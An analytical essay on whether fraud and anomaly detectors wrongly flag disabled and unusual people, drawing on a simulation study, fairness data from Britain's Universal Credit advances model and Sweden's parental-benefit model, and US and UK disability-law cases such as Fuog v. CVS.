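Phone checks help most with the customers whom detectors are most likely to misread. Pollanen's census exercise suggested that these are people who happen to have many of the attributes that detectors watch for. Some argue more broadly that disabled people are especially likely to be misread, because their lives look unusual in the data. The few figures that governments have released on whom their fraud models flag only partly support this argument.

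### The argument that disabled people are outliers

The best-known version comes from Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto. She pictures people's needs as a scatterplot shaped like an exploding star. Most of the points crowd together in the middle. The rest spread thinly towards the edges, far from the centre and also far from each other, and disabled people are more often out there. Applied to fraud detection, her argument has four premises:

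1. Disabled people's behaviour and circumstances often lie far from the average.
2. Disabled people also differ from one another, so their records don't form one large group that a system could learn to recognise.
3. Systems fitted to the bulk of the data make more mistakes about people who are far from it.
4. Anomaly detectors count distance from the bulk as a reason for suspicion.

If all four hold, detectors will wrongly flag disabled people more often than others.

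Treviranus gives an example from a simulated test of models for steering driverless cars through junctions. In the simulation, the models drove into a friend of hers who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. After the developers trained them on more examples of people in wheelchairs, the models drove into her with greater confidence, because she was unusual even among wheelchair users, nearly all of whom move in the direction they face.

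Some of the premises are much better supported than others. Few people would dispute that disabled people differ from one another, since blindness, epilepsy and chronic pain change a person's habits in different ways. Whether their records lie far from the average depends on what the detector measures. A blind customer who uses a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud, may have very unusual records on a website that tracks mouse movements but ordinary ones at a bank that records only her card payments. Answering the question therefore requires data on each detector, and very little exists.

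Unsupervised detectors are designed to rate customers as more suspicious the more they differ from most others. Supervised models are not, but they can still score a very unusual customer wrongly, because their training data includes few people like her and her score is based mostly on the behavior of people unlike her.

### What happens to thin and scattered groups

In *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (2024), Ding, Xi and Akoglu used simulations to test whether unsupervised detectors make more mistakes about people far from the bulk of the data. They generated two groups of 1,000 imaginary people with the same rate of wrongdoing, 5% or 10%. Of each person's fifteen features, five reflected wrongdoing, five differed between the groups but had nothing to do with wrongdoing, and five were unrelated to either. In some datasets the wrongdoers behaved alike, as a fraud ring might, and in others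 each was odd in a different way.

The researchers then distorted the data for one group in four ways: they removed some of its members at random, removed only some of its wrongdoers, made its measurements noisier, or gave some members a mixture of both groups' features, which broke the group into small clusters. After each change they ran four detectors:

- Local Outlier Factor compares how tightly packed the points are around a person with how tightly packed they are around that person's neighbours.
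- Isolation Forest cuts the data at random and scores people by how few cuts it takes to separate them from everyone else.
- DeepAE is a neural network that compresses each record and rebuilds it. Records that it rebuilds badly get high scores.
- FairOD is a similar network with extra terms in its training that push it to flag both groups, and to catch wrongdoers in both, at equal rates.

Removing members from a group raised its false positive rate under Isolation Forest and DeepAE. Under Local Outlier Factor, the larger group had the higher rate, because wrongdoers in the smaller group were now about as far from their neighbours as its honest members were, so the detector missed them. FairOD was hardly affected. When one group's measurements were noisier and each wrongdoer was unusual in a different way, all four detectors flagged more innocent members of the noisier group.

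Breaking a group into small clusters comes closest to Treviranus's description of people who differ from each other as well as from the majority. Local Outlier Factor flagged more and more of the small clusters, and past a certain point it flagged nobody in the other group. Isolation Forest did better because it can split on the features that reflect wrongdoing and leave out the rest. But the broken-up group had a higher false positive rate under all four detectors, including FairOD, which had equalised the flag rates.

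Ding and colleagues stress that a group can get this treatment even when the data aren't faulty, because the group may be naturally sparse or made up of many small clusters. One of their examples is a 2011 controversy in which Google and Facebook tried to block users with uncommon names and may have discriminated against people with African first names.

The simulation supports the claim that some detectors misclassify members of sparse and scattered groups, and it shows how much the result depends on the detector. It can't show how many real customers belong to such groups, or whether disabled customers do. The simulated people were drawn from bell curves, and even after the heaviest thinning the smaller group had about 200 members, far more than a bank's data would contain for many rare conditions. The simulation also used the best settings for each dataset and flagged exactly as many people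 as there were wrongdoers. A real bank doesn't know that number, so its mistakes could well be worse.

### The Universal Credit advances model

Some of the fullest official figures on a fraud model in use come from Britain. People who claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance, which is a loan to cover the weeks before their first payment. In 2024–25 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion in total, or about £570 each. Advances had been an easy target for fraud. In the year and a half after applications went online, auditors found about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims, worth between £98 million and £147 million, according to *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026).

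DWP introduced its supervised model in 2021. The model is trained on the outcomes of past requests and estimates the probability that a new request is fraudulent. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the official transparency record of December 2025, describes a more careful design than most firms do. When the model rates a request high risk, a member of staff looks at the available information and approves or refuses the advance. Staff don't see the score or know that the model sent the case. DWP also mixes in a random sample of requests that the model rated low risk, so that reviewers can't assume a case is suspicious and DWP can learn how much fraud the model misses.

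DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers April 2024 to March 2025. Its headline figure is that the model was 2.9 times as good at finding fraud as a random control sample. DWP says the control sample combined high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the sample came from each group, the ratio could not exceed 2, because that half of the sample drawn from high-risk requests would have the same fraud rate as the model's own referrals. The figure makes sense if DWP drew the same percentage of each group, so that the sample mirrored all requests.

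That reading lets us estimate the precision, which DWP does not give. DWP puts fraud and error on advances at between £0 and £60 million, or at most 7.5% of the money. If the share of requests involving fraud or error is similar, precision is at most about 22% (2.9 times 7.5%), so at least about 78 of every 100 people flagged would have been approved.

The assessment compares groups by flag rate, the share of a group's requests that the model rated high risk, and by precision, which here means the share of those flagged requests that staff refused. DWP divides each group's figure by that of a comparison group, so a ratio of 1 means no difference, and calls a ratio notable if it is below 0.80 or above 1.25.

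| Group | Compared with | Flag rate ratio | Precision ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
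| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The oldest claimants fit the outlier argument very well. Most people over 66 can't claim Universal Credit, and those in the data got there through a younger partner or by moving over from an older benefit. They made up 0.1% of the cases. The model flagged them 49 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and its flags on them were right less than a quarter as often. DWP warns that the small sample makes these figures unreliable. But a group that the model had hardly met in training is where one would expect it to go wrong. (The ratio also limits how many people the model flags. Since it can't have flagged more than 100% of the oldest group, it flagged at most 2% of those aged 35 to 44.)

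The 55-to-65 group was not a tiny sample. Its flag rate was 2.8 times as high and its precision was 0.58 times as high, so staff set aside more than 2.8 times as many flags per request. For non-UK nationals, they set aside at least 2.27 times as many.

Claimants who reported an illness provide the closest test in the data of the outlier argument as it applies to disabled people, and the results go against it. The model flagged these claimants about a third as often as others. It was wrong more often when it did flag them, but they still had fewer false alarms per request. They would have had more only if staff had refused over 79% of the flagged requests from other claimants, and the estimate above suggests 22% at most. One possible reason for the low flag rate is that people who invent a claim to get quick money don't bother to invent an illness as well.

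DWP judges the model by whether the two ratios move in the same direction, so it counted the results for illness and for couples as good because both ratios were below 1. This test is weak because a model could pass it while being wrong about nearly everyone it flagged in some group, so long as it flagged that group slightly less often than average. When DWP's model flagged somebody in a couple, it was right only 0.24 times as often as when it flagged a single claimant. DWP did find the results for older claimants and non-UK nationals inconsistent, said the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect", and promised to retrain it.

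In all the precision figures, a flag counts as correct if staff refused the claim, even if the claimant was honest but couldn't produce a document in time. Blind review stops staff from deferring to the score, but it doesn't stop them from being harder on foreign claimants for reasons of their own.

### What the flags cost and what they saved

The median delay for people whom staff approved was one day. That is a mild burden compared with a frozen account, although people usually ask for an advance because they have run out of money. The median doesn't show the longest waits, and it excludes honest people whom staff refused, though they can apply again.

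Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, told MPs in a letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, that refusing about 7,000 requests had directly saved under £5.0 million over three years. That is at most about £700 per refusal. If precision was 22%, then for each refusal about three and a half innocent people had to wait, and the checks were worthwhile as long as a day's wait cost each of them less than about £200. If the true fraud rate was a quarter of DWP's upper estimate, about 17 innocent people had to wait for each refusal, and the break-even cost falls to about £40. Neither break-even figure accounts for the cost of staff or software, and Trendall reports that DWP would not say whether the savings had covered the cost of the tool.

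The case for the model is that the alternatives were worse. Previously, claimants had to attend an interview before getting an advance, which burdened all the honest ones. DWP also says that the model, as one of several controls, helped to more than halve fraud on advances. That is hard to check because, according to Schofield, the department has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure this fraud and infers it from wider statistics. The random sample of low-risk requests seems like it could provide a rough measurement.

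The department wrote to MPs again about the model's effectiveness on 10 July 2026 (Public Accounts Committee, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). The ratios in the table predate the retraining.

IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records a separate inquiry into the nationality figures by the Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens living in Britain. DWP showed the authority's staff that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model", and the authority closed the case, satisfied that these citizens faced no increased risk of disadvantage. But leaving out nationality doesn't prevent unequal flags. The detectors in the simulation by Ding and colleagues didn't use group membership either, yet they treated the groups unequally because the groups differed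 in other features. The authority's conclusion could still be right if EU citizens do much better than other non-UK nationals, whom DWP counts together with them, or if a day's delay doesn't count as a disadvantage.

### Why DWP did not measure disability

Claimants can choose whether to answer DWP's questions on disability, ethnicity and other protected characteristics. DWP analyses a characteristic only when at least 70% of the relevant people have answered, since those who answer may differ from those who don't. Fewer than 70% of the people the model flagged had answered. Age was the only protected characteristic DWP could analyse, because everyone gives a date of birth.

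The illness figure comes from a different question, which every claim includes: "Do you have any disabilities, illnesses, or ongoing conditions?" DWP refuses to treat the answers as a measure of disability, because people say yes for conditions outside the legal definition. That is legally reasonable, but the answers are still informative about the people this section covers.

An earlier DWP analysis, from February 2024, reported a disparity by disability, as well as by age, marital status and nationality. DWP released it only after a freedom-of-information request. The two analyses may be consistent, although they seem to conflict. In 2024–25, flags on people who reported an illness were correct only 0.55 times as often, which is also a disparity to their disadvantage. An analysis would report this problem if it looked mainly at how often flags were correct, but not if it looked at how often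 the model flagged people.

DWP could at least compare flag rates for people who do and don't receive Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit it also pays. Receiving it is not the legal definition of disability either, but a rough comparison with its weakness stated would be more useful than none. Amnesty International therefore went a little too far when it complained, in evidence that Trendall quotes, that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

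Newer checks leave the same gap. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and with what results for each protected characteristic. The reply in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) gave no rates and said that DWP does not use such models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. The advances model sends requests to staff for a check before payment, which the department evidently doesn't count as an investigation. A month later IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing a model to choose which existing claims to review, with staff again making the decisions. These reviews put income that people already live on at risk, so a wrong flag could do more harm than a day's wait for a loan.

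### Sweden's parental-benefit model

Sweden is a useful comparison because journalists obtained the results of a random sample and could estimate false positive rates directly. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency used a machine-learning model to flag suspicious claims for temporary parental benefit, which pays parents who stay at home with a sick child. The agency refused for three years to release data on the model, so the reporters got the data from the body that supervises the agency, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine*, an account of an investigation with the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet.

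The data cover 6,129 claims that the agency investigated in 2017. The model chose 5,082 of them from about 978,000 applicants, and the agency drew the other 1,047 at random. The random cases indicate how often each group makes mistakes, and the women among them made no more mistakes than the men. The figures below compare how the model treated each group with how it treated the opposite one.

| Group | Flag rate ratio | False positive rate ratio | Precision ratio |
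| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| People of foreign background | almost 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| People without a degree | 3.31 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| People on below-median income | 2.97 | over 3 | 1.09 |

A woman who had filled in her claim correctly was over 1.7 times as likely to be investigated as a man who had done the same. The reporters never saw the model or its inputs, so they can't explain the difference, and the data are from 2017. They also estimated each group's share of all applicants from the random sample of only 1,047 cases, which leaves some room for error, though hardly enough to account for threefold gaps.

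Mistakes in this data aren't necessarily fraud. In the random sample behind the agency's fraud estimates, 20.2% of applications contained at least one wrongly paid day. The agency counted any application with two or more wrong days as intentional, without investigating whether it was, and refused to explain why it chose two. By that rule, nearly a quarter of the faulty applications were fraud. Lighthouse Reports calculated that a limit of four days would have reduced the share to just over 6%. A rule like the agency's can label innocent parents as fraudsters when they lose track of which days they worked while looking after a feverish child.

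The agency later wrote its own fairness test. A group fails the first step if its share of the flagged cases is at least double or at most half its share of the random sample, or if the two shares differ by more than 30 percentage points. Only groups that fail go on to the second step, which checks precision. Men made up 44% of the random sample, so their share of the flagged cases could fall almost to 22% without failing the first step. The model could then flag about three and a half times as many women as men and still pass. The model passed when the reporters ran the 2017 data through the test.

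The agency did not dispute the findings. It replied that selecting one group more often is no disadvantage because a human investigator always makes the final decision. DWP also relies on human decisions, but it can cite a one-day delay. An investigation in Sweden could leave a family without benefits for weeks, and the human decision at the end does not undo that.

The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025, and Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model* reports that the agency then stopped using the model. IMY closed the matter in its *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*. The agency (Försäkringskassan in Swedish) still uses risk scoring. Its 2026 plan describes an existing risk profile for sick pay, and the government has asked it to consider adding employers' monthly wage reports to such profiles. Everyone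 who claims sick pay is ill, so any errors in that profile will fall on people with health problems.

### Why the measures of fairness disagree

The British and Swedish figures come from several measures, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. According to Lighthouse Reports, this became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica showed that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals more often than white ones. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, rejected that way of measuring bias.

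A system can treat groups equally in its flag rates, its false positive rates or its precision. DWP used flag rates and precision. Lighthouse Reports used all three and some others, including "equal burden", which means that a group's share of the flagged cases matches its share of the real mistakes. Ding and colleagues used the three and the share of wrongdoers that the detector catches.

When base rates differ, a system can't have equal flag rates, equal precision and an equal share of fraud caught in each group all at once, and a line of arithmetic shows why:

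precision = base rate × share of fraud caught ÷ flag rate

Suppose that two groups have 10,000 members each, with 100 fraudsters in one and 300 in the other. If the system flags 200 people in each group and is right 40% of the time in both, it catches 80 fraudsters in each, which is 80% of the fraudsters in the first group but only 27% in the second. To catch 80% in the second group at the same precision, it would have to flag 600 people, of whom 360 would be innocent. An honest member of the second group would then have a 3.7% chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 1.2% in the first. Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) proves more generally that when base rates differ, an imperfect system with equal precision across groups cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates.

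In the Swedish figures, the model flagged people of foreign background almost two and a half times as often as others, and its flags on them were right 1.2 times as often. Equalizing precision would therefore mean flagging even more of them, while equalizing flag rates would mean flagging far fewer. In Britain, the precision ratio for non-UK nationals is 0.97, which is almost equal, but their flag rate ratio is 2.27.

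Lighthouse Reports observes that governments tend to prefer precision as a measure. This is probably because precision shows whether investigators' time is well spent. An honest customer wants to know the false positive rate, which is how likely the system is to flag people like her who have done nothing wrong. That seems the right measure to put first when a customer may lose her account. A firm needs a random sample of cases to estimate it properly, because otherwise it never finds out which of the customers it didn't flag were innocent.

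There is a serious case for tolerating some inequality between groups. Ding and colleagues think it may be appropriate to penalise groups at different rates where evidence shows that their crime rates differ. Cimpean and colleagues were doubtful about checking one continent's payments more often for that reason. It is easy to defend sending a higher-risk group an extra text message, but much harder to defend tripling an honest person's chance of losing her income because of what others in her group did. The measured differences in crime rates may also come from years of checking that group more closely.

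### Groups too small to measure

All of these measures need groups large enough to count, but Treviranus's argument is about people who don't belong to large groups. Suppose that a bank's detector wrongly flags 1% of all customers, and that 200 customers share a rare condition. At that rate, it would flag about two of the 200. If the condition tripled the rate, it would flag about six on average. With numbers this small, the usual statistical test, which accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, needs at least six flags to detect a difference, so the bank would miss the tripled rate about 45% of the time. If only 20 customers had the condition, the detector would most likely flag none of them even at the tripled rate, leaving the bank with no flags to test.

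Merging small groups into a large one gives reliable numbers but can hide a subgroup that is flagged unusually often. DWP's flag rate ratio of 0.37 for claimants who reported an illness is an average over many conditions. The ratio would still be 0.37 if the model flagged one in a hundred of these claimants ten times as often as healthy claimants and the other 99 about 0.27 times as often. Nobody outside DWP can tell whether such a subgroup exists. Neither DWP nor Lighthouse Reports could study combinations of characteristics, so their results don't show how often older foreign claimants with a rare illness are flagged.

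A firm can test how its detector treats disabled customers one record at a time. Ding and colleagues define a fair detector as one whose flags depend only on the features that reflect wrongdoing. A bank can take an honest customer's record, change only a detail that comes from her condition, such as the hour at which she pays or the time she takes to fill in a form, and see whether the detector flags it. This test needs no disability data or minimum group size, but someone has to think of the right detail to change. Disabled customers are the people most likely to know, so the bank should pay some of them to help design the tests.

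## What disability law requires of a neutral fraud rule

Suppose the bank runs such a test and finds that its detector flags an honest customer only because her condition makes her slow to fill in forms. The rule behind the flag is neutral, meaning it does not refer to disability and applies to everybody, but it can still be unlawful. US courts recognise three main ways to challenge such a rule, and Britain's Equality Act 2010 has a rough counterpart to each.

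Most US cases rest on three statutes. Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers private businesses that serve the public, including banks and pharmacies. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 covers federal agencies and organisations that receive federal money. The Affordable Care Act applies similar protection to federally funded health programmes. Judges usually analyse the three together. Under all of them, the customer must first show that she is disabled, which generally means that an impairment substantially limits a major activity such as walking, working or caring for herself.

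| Claim | What a US customer must show | Nearest part of the Equality Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proxy for disability | The rule picks people by a trait so closely tied to disability that using it amounts to using disability | Section 15, discrimination arising from disability |
| Denial of meaningful access | The rule shuts disabled people out of a service that stays open to others | Section 19, indirect discrimination |
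| Refusal of a reasonable adjustment | She needed a change to the rule, the change was reasonable, and the firm refused it | Section 20, duty to make adjustments |

### Proxies, access and adjustments

A proxy is a trait that stands in for disability. A shop that banned wheelchairs could not defend itself by pointing out that the ban doesn't mention disabled people. For less obvious traits, courts ask how closely the trait fits the group. Suppose that 100,000 patients take opioids and 40,000 of them are disabled. A pharmacy refuses the 2,000 largest prescriptions, of which 1,800 belong to disabled patients. The fit looks close, because 90% of the refused patients are disabled, compared with 40% of all the patients. But the rule affects only 4.5% of the disabled patients, so a court might conclude that prescription size isn't a proxy for disability. The 4.5% figure seems a poor guide, because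 a wheelchair ban would also affect only a minority of disabled people.

US law treats proxy discrimination as a form of intentional discrimination. This works for a manager who chooses a trait in order to exclude people, but less well for a learned model, which can pick up stand-ins for a protected group from its data although nobody meant it to (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*). Section 15 of the Equality Act requires no proof of motive and no comparison with other people. It forbids treating a disabled person unfavourably because of "something arising in consequence of" the disability, unless the firm can show that the treatment is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. If a bank closes a blind customer's account because her screen reader set off an alarm meant for automated programs, the bank has to justify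 the closure under section 15.

Disparate impact is the legal term for the harm that a neutral rule does to one group more than to others. In *Alexander v. Choate* (1985), the US Supreme Court decided that not every unequal effect is discrimination, and that the test is whether disabled people have meaningful access to the service. The classic example is *Crowder v. Kitagawa* (1996), which concerned Hawaii's 120-day quarantine for all carnivorous animals arriving in the state. The rule kept out blind people who relied on guide dogs, while other visitors could still come and go. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this denied blind people meaningful access.

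Under section 19, a rule is indirectly discriminatory if it puts people with the customer's disability, including her, at a particular disadvantage compared with people who don't have it, and the firm cannot justify the rule as proportionate. A customer with a rare condition may have few others to point to as evidence of a shared disadvantage, so section 15 is the easier claim for her.

The third claim asks the firm to change the rule for her. Title III requires reasonable changes to a firm's policies when disabled people need them to use a service, unless the firm can show that this would fundamentally alter the service. Courts weigh the cost, the disruption and any risk to safety. They also ask whether, without the change, she would be denied an experience like that of other customers. In Britain, section 20 requires reasonable adjustments when a rule puts disabled people at a disadvantage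 that is more than minor or trivial. A service provider owes this duty to disabled people generally, so it has to anticipate their needs instead of waiting for a complaint. It can't charge the customer for the adjustment.

According to DWP's figures, its model for Universal Credit advances flagged claimants who reported an illness about a third as often as others, so a claim based on flag rates would probably fail. A claimant flagged because of her illness could still ask for an adjustment, since the low overall rate doesn't help her.

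### Fuog v. CVS

The fullest US ruling on a neutral safety limit that shut out a disabled customer is *Fuog v. CVS Pharmacy, Inc.* (2022), by Judge William Smith of the federal court in Rhode Island. Edith Fuog was diagnosed with breast cancer in 2011, later caught MRSA, and has chronic pain for which her doctors prescribe opioids. By her account, six CVS pharmacies in Florida and about two dozen others refused to fill her prescriptions. She said she offered her medical records every time, begged pharmacists to call her doctor on his personal phone, and complained at least twice to head office, which didn't reply. She also said one pharmacy manager told her that the federal drug agency was watching and that filling the prescription was "too much of a liability and a risk".

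Fuog blamed a misreading of medical guidance. In 2016 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, advised doctors to avoid raising a patient's opioids to 90 morphine milligram equivalents (MME, a common scale for different opioids) a day, or to justify the decision carefully. It also said that acute pain rarely needs more than seven days' supply. The guidance was for clinicians treating patients who were starting opioids, and it excluded cancer treatment and palliative care. Fuog alleged that CVS, after more than 2,000 lawsuits over dispensing opioids too freely, had turned the two figures into a fixed limit and pressed its pharmacists to refuse any prescription above both. Such a limit would be the simplest kind of anomaly detector, a company policy that used no AI.

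Judge Smith had dismissed an earlier version of the complaint in September 2021. Fuog added more detail about the limit and studies linking disability to large opioid prescriptions, and on 10 May 2022 Smith let her main claims proceed. At this stage a US judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they make a plausible case. Smith thought they did, because refusals at nearly 30 branches suggested a policy, and the American Medical Association, a federal task force and the CDC itself had all found organisations misapplying the guidance. He dropped CVS Caremark, the arm of the company that manages drug benefits for insurers, because the complaint contained too little about it.

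He found the proxy claim plausible because the studies suggested a close enough fit between disability and very large prescriptions. Determining how close the fit was would require expert testimony.

The claim about access depended on what service CVS was providing, which he defined as having a prescription filled according to the professional judgment of both the doctor and the pharmacist. He wrote that CVS had "every right and every reason" to scrutinise large opioid prescriptions, but that it could not use a blanket corporate policy that took the decision away from them.

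CVS had three objections to the claim for an adjustment: Fuog had never asked for one, she really wanted CVS to abandon the policy, and CVS also refused people without disabilities who exceeded the limit. The judge rejected all three. The judge reasoned that Fuog had made a sufficient request by offering her records and writing to head office. CVS could keep its extra scrutiny and add a process for patients who needed large doses, such as prior approval or an appeal against refusals. And Fuog was asking for what other opioid patients already had, a decision by a doctor and a pharmacist.

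Fuog told a reporter that the judge had basically said "there's no doubt that there's discrimination going on", according to Pain News Network's *Class Action Lawsuit by Pain Patient Against CVS Moves Forward*. The judge had actually said that nobody disputed her disability and that she would have much to prove. Nobody had yet established that CVS had the alleged limit, let alone that it was illegal. There seems to have been no later ruling, and many suits of this kind are settled privately or withdrawn.

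### Why Smith v. Walgreens failed

Another chronic pain patient, Susan Smith, sued Walgreens and Costco in August 2020 on similar grounds and lost. She has epilepsy and has lived with back pain since a car crash in 2010, and she had taken the same dose of morphine since 2012. In one incident she described, a Walgreens pharmacist asked her doctor to fill in detailed forms and then refused the prescription because the "i" in "morphine" had no dot.

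In *Smith v. Walgreens Boots Alliance, Inc.* (2021), Judge Charles Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed a disability discrimination suit over opioid prescriptions. He did not doubt that the plaintiff was disabled, but he did not accept that everyone with chronic pain is. He also did not find it plausible that Walgreens applied a fixed dose limit. Its pharmacists had reviewed her medical history, asked for a diagnosis code and told her to buy an overdose antidote, which would have been unnecessary if they were deciding on dose alone. Walgreens had also regularly filled her prescriptions for about eight years. The claim against Costco failed because she had alleged that it sold opioids to nobody, and refusing everyone isn't discrimination.

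After a second dismissal in August 2021, Smith's lawyers alleged the same limit as Fuog's, 90 MME and seven days. But they conceded that Walgreens sometimes filled prescriptions above it, and they never stated that her own dose was over 90 MME. Judge Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ended the case, *Smith v. Walgreens Boots Alliance, Inc.*, in September 2022. The Ninth Circuit rejected her appeal in January 2024, in *Smith v. Walgreens Boots Alliance, Inc.* (2024). It noted that none of her studies mentioned a dose and duration limit, so she hadn't shown that people above it were mostly disabled. The decision is unpublished and doesn't bind later courts.

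Smith's case differed from Fuog's partly in its facts. Fuog described about 30 refusals and no successes, while Smith described intermittent trouble at a chain that usually served her. But the courts also disagreed on the legal definition of the service, which matters for every fraud rule. Judge Breyer defined the service as filling prescriptions above the limit. Under that definition, everyone who uses the service meets the same obstacles, disabled or not, so the policy can't have an unequal effect.

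That reasoning seems too broad, because any rule treats everyone who breaks it alike. If the court in *Crowder* had defined Hawaii's service as entry with a dog, the claim would have failed too, since sighted dog owners faced the same quarantine as blind ones. Judge Breyer distinguished *Crowder* on the ground that Hawaii remained open to sighted visitors, but Walgreens also remained open to patients with smaller prescriptions. A bank could likewise define its service as "payments that pass our checks", and its checks would never count as discrimination. The broader definition in *Fuog* leaves a real question for a court to decide.

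The two cases also suggest that a vague rule is harder to challenge than a clear one. Fuog's earlier complaint failed partly because it named no specific limit. Pain News Network's *Walgreens and CVS Rated 'Most Difficult' for Opioid Prescriptions* describes a checklist Walgreens adopted in 2013, whose warning signs included paying cash, asking for an early refill and taking a high number of pills. A patient refused under such a list can't easily tell which sign counted against her. If a learned model combining hundreds of features refused her, she would have even less idea of what to allege. Zuiderveen Borgesius likewise says that people subject to opaque systems can't assess whether they have suffered discrimination.

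### Extra checks at the airport

*Fuog* allows a firm to scrutinise disabled customers more closely, and *Ruskai v. Pistole* (Kayatta, 2014) shows how far such scrutiny can go. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Rhode Island, decided this airport security case. Mary Beth Ruskai had a metal joint replacement and had to fly for work. Walk-through metal detectors flagged her every time. At checkpoints without body scanners, Transportation Security Administration (TSA) officers then patted her down, including around the breasts and groin, to look for metal and non-metal weapons.

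Ruskai argued that officers should look only for metal, because metal had set off the alarm. She said they could use a hand-held detector, read her medical documents and pat her down only where the detector sounded. The court disagreed because recent plots had used non-metallic explosives, which a hand-held metal detector can't find, and because officers at a busy checkpoint can't tell whether a medical document is real. TSA had to stop her anyway, so searching for other weapons at the same time added little burden.

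The weak part of TSA's case was that most passengers at those checkpoints boarded without any search for non-metallic explosives. The judges accepted that the evidence didn't show whether passengers who set off a metal alarm were more likely to carry such explosives. For that purpose the alarm worked roughly like a random draw, except that it selected the same people on every trip. A real random draw would have spread the burden, but the court thought TSA could reasonably prefer a few standard procedures for its roughly 60,000 staff. The court also expected the problem to shrink because TSA was extending PreCheck to more checkpoints. Ruskai belonged to this scheme, in which travellers pass background checks in advance and get a more limited pat-down.

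Most of the opinion in *Ruskai v. Pistole* (2014), available on Justia, concerns the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, which doesn't require the government to choose the least intrusive method. The court also rejected Ruskai's disability claim, holding that TSA could refuse the changes she requested without violating the Rehabilitation Act. Judge Smith cited the case in *Fuog* to support letting CVS examine large prescriptions carefully.

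| Case | What the customer faced | Could she still get the service? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fuog v. CVS | An alleged fixed limit on dose and duration | No, after nearly 30 attempts | Main claims went ahead in 2022, with nothing proved |
| Smith v. Walgreens | Alleged pressure on pharmacists not to exceed a similar limit | Usually, with obstacles and some refusals | Dismissed in 2021 and 2022, appeal lost in 2024 |
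| Ruskai v. Pistole | A pat-down after a metal detector alarm | Yes, after the search | Court upheld the searches in 2014 |

Ruskai always reached her plane, so the court had to decide only whether the search was reasonable. Fuog alleged that nothing she could show a pharmacist would have made any difference. By the same reasoning, a bank is on fairly safe ground if it asks a flagged disabled customer for one more proof that she is able to give, and on much weaker ground if it refuses her whatever she provides. (Some customers can't complete the extra check itself, which raises separate problems.)

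### Defences and replies

A firm may reply that it didn't know the customer was disabled. This is usually true when a detector raises a flag, because an unusual payment record doesn't reveal a disability. US courts often expect the customer to ask for an adjustment, but Judge Breyer noted in 2021 that she doesn't have to use particular words and that some courts require no request at all. She only has to tell the firm that she needs a change because of a medical condition. The firm may therefore learn of the disability during a phone call about the flag, so staff who make such calls need to recognise a request for an adjustment.

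A firm's knowledge also affects damages. US courts generally award them under section 504 only for intentional discrimination, and most accept deliberate indifference as proof of intent, meaning that the firm knew harm to a protected right was substantially likely and did nothing. In the Walgreens case, the Ninth Circuit found that customer complaints and the CDC's warnings were too general to show that the company knew its policy would harm disabled people in particular. This gives firms an unfortunate reason not to measure how their detectors treat disabled customers, since a firm with no figures can more easily say it didn't know.

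British law is stricter about ignorance. Under section 15, the firm has a defence only if it didn't know of the disability and couldn't reasonably have been expected to know. It can be liable even if it didn't know that the disability caused the behaviour. In *City of York Council v Grosset* (2018), a school dismissed a teacher with cystic fibrosis for showing a class an 18-rated film, and later medical evidence linked his error of judgment to stress arising from his condition. The school hadn't known of the link, but the Court of Appeal held that knowing of his illness was enough to rule out the defence. A bank that has a customer's epilepsy on file could be in the same position if it closes her account over a muddled series of payments made after a seizure. Service providers can't plead ignorance of an individual's disability under the section 20 duty, because they have to plan for disabled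 customers in advance.

Another defence is that the rule serves a legitimate aim, such as stopping fraud or drug diversion. Pharmacies can get into trouble for doing too little to stop diversion. The Rhode Island Attorney General accused several chains of having such ineffective controls that they dispensed huge quantities of opioids. In December 2024 the Justice Department sued CVS, alleging that it knowingly filled invalid opioid prescriptions, according to Law360's *United States of America et al v. CVS Health Corporation et al*. In 2025 CVS asked the court to dismiss most of that case, arguing that the government hadn't shown wilful wrongdoing. CVS was also sued for refusing valid prescriptions, and a fixed limit must look attractive to a company facing both kinds of lawsuit.

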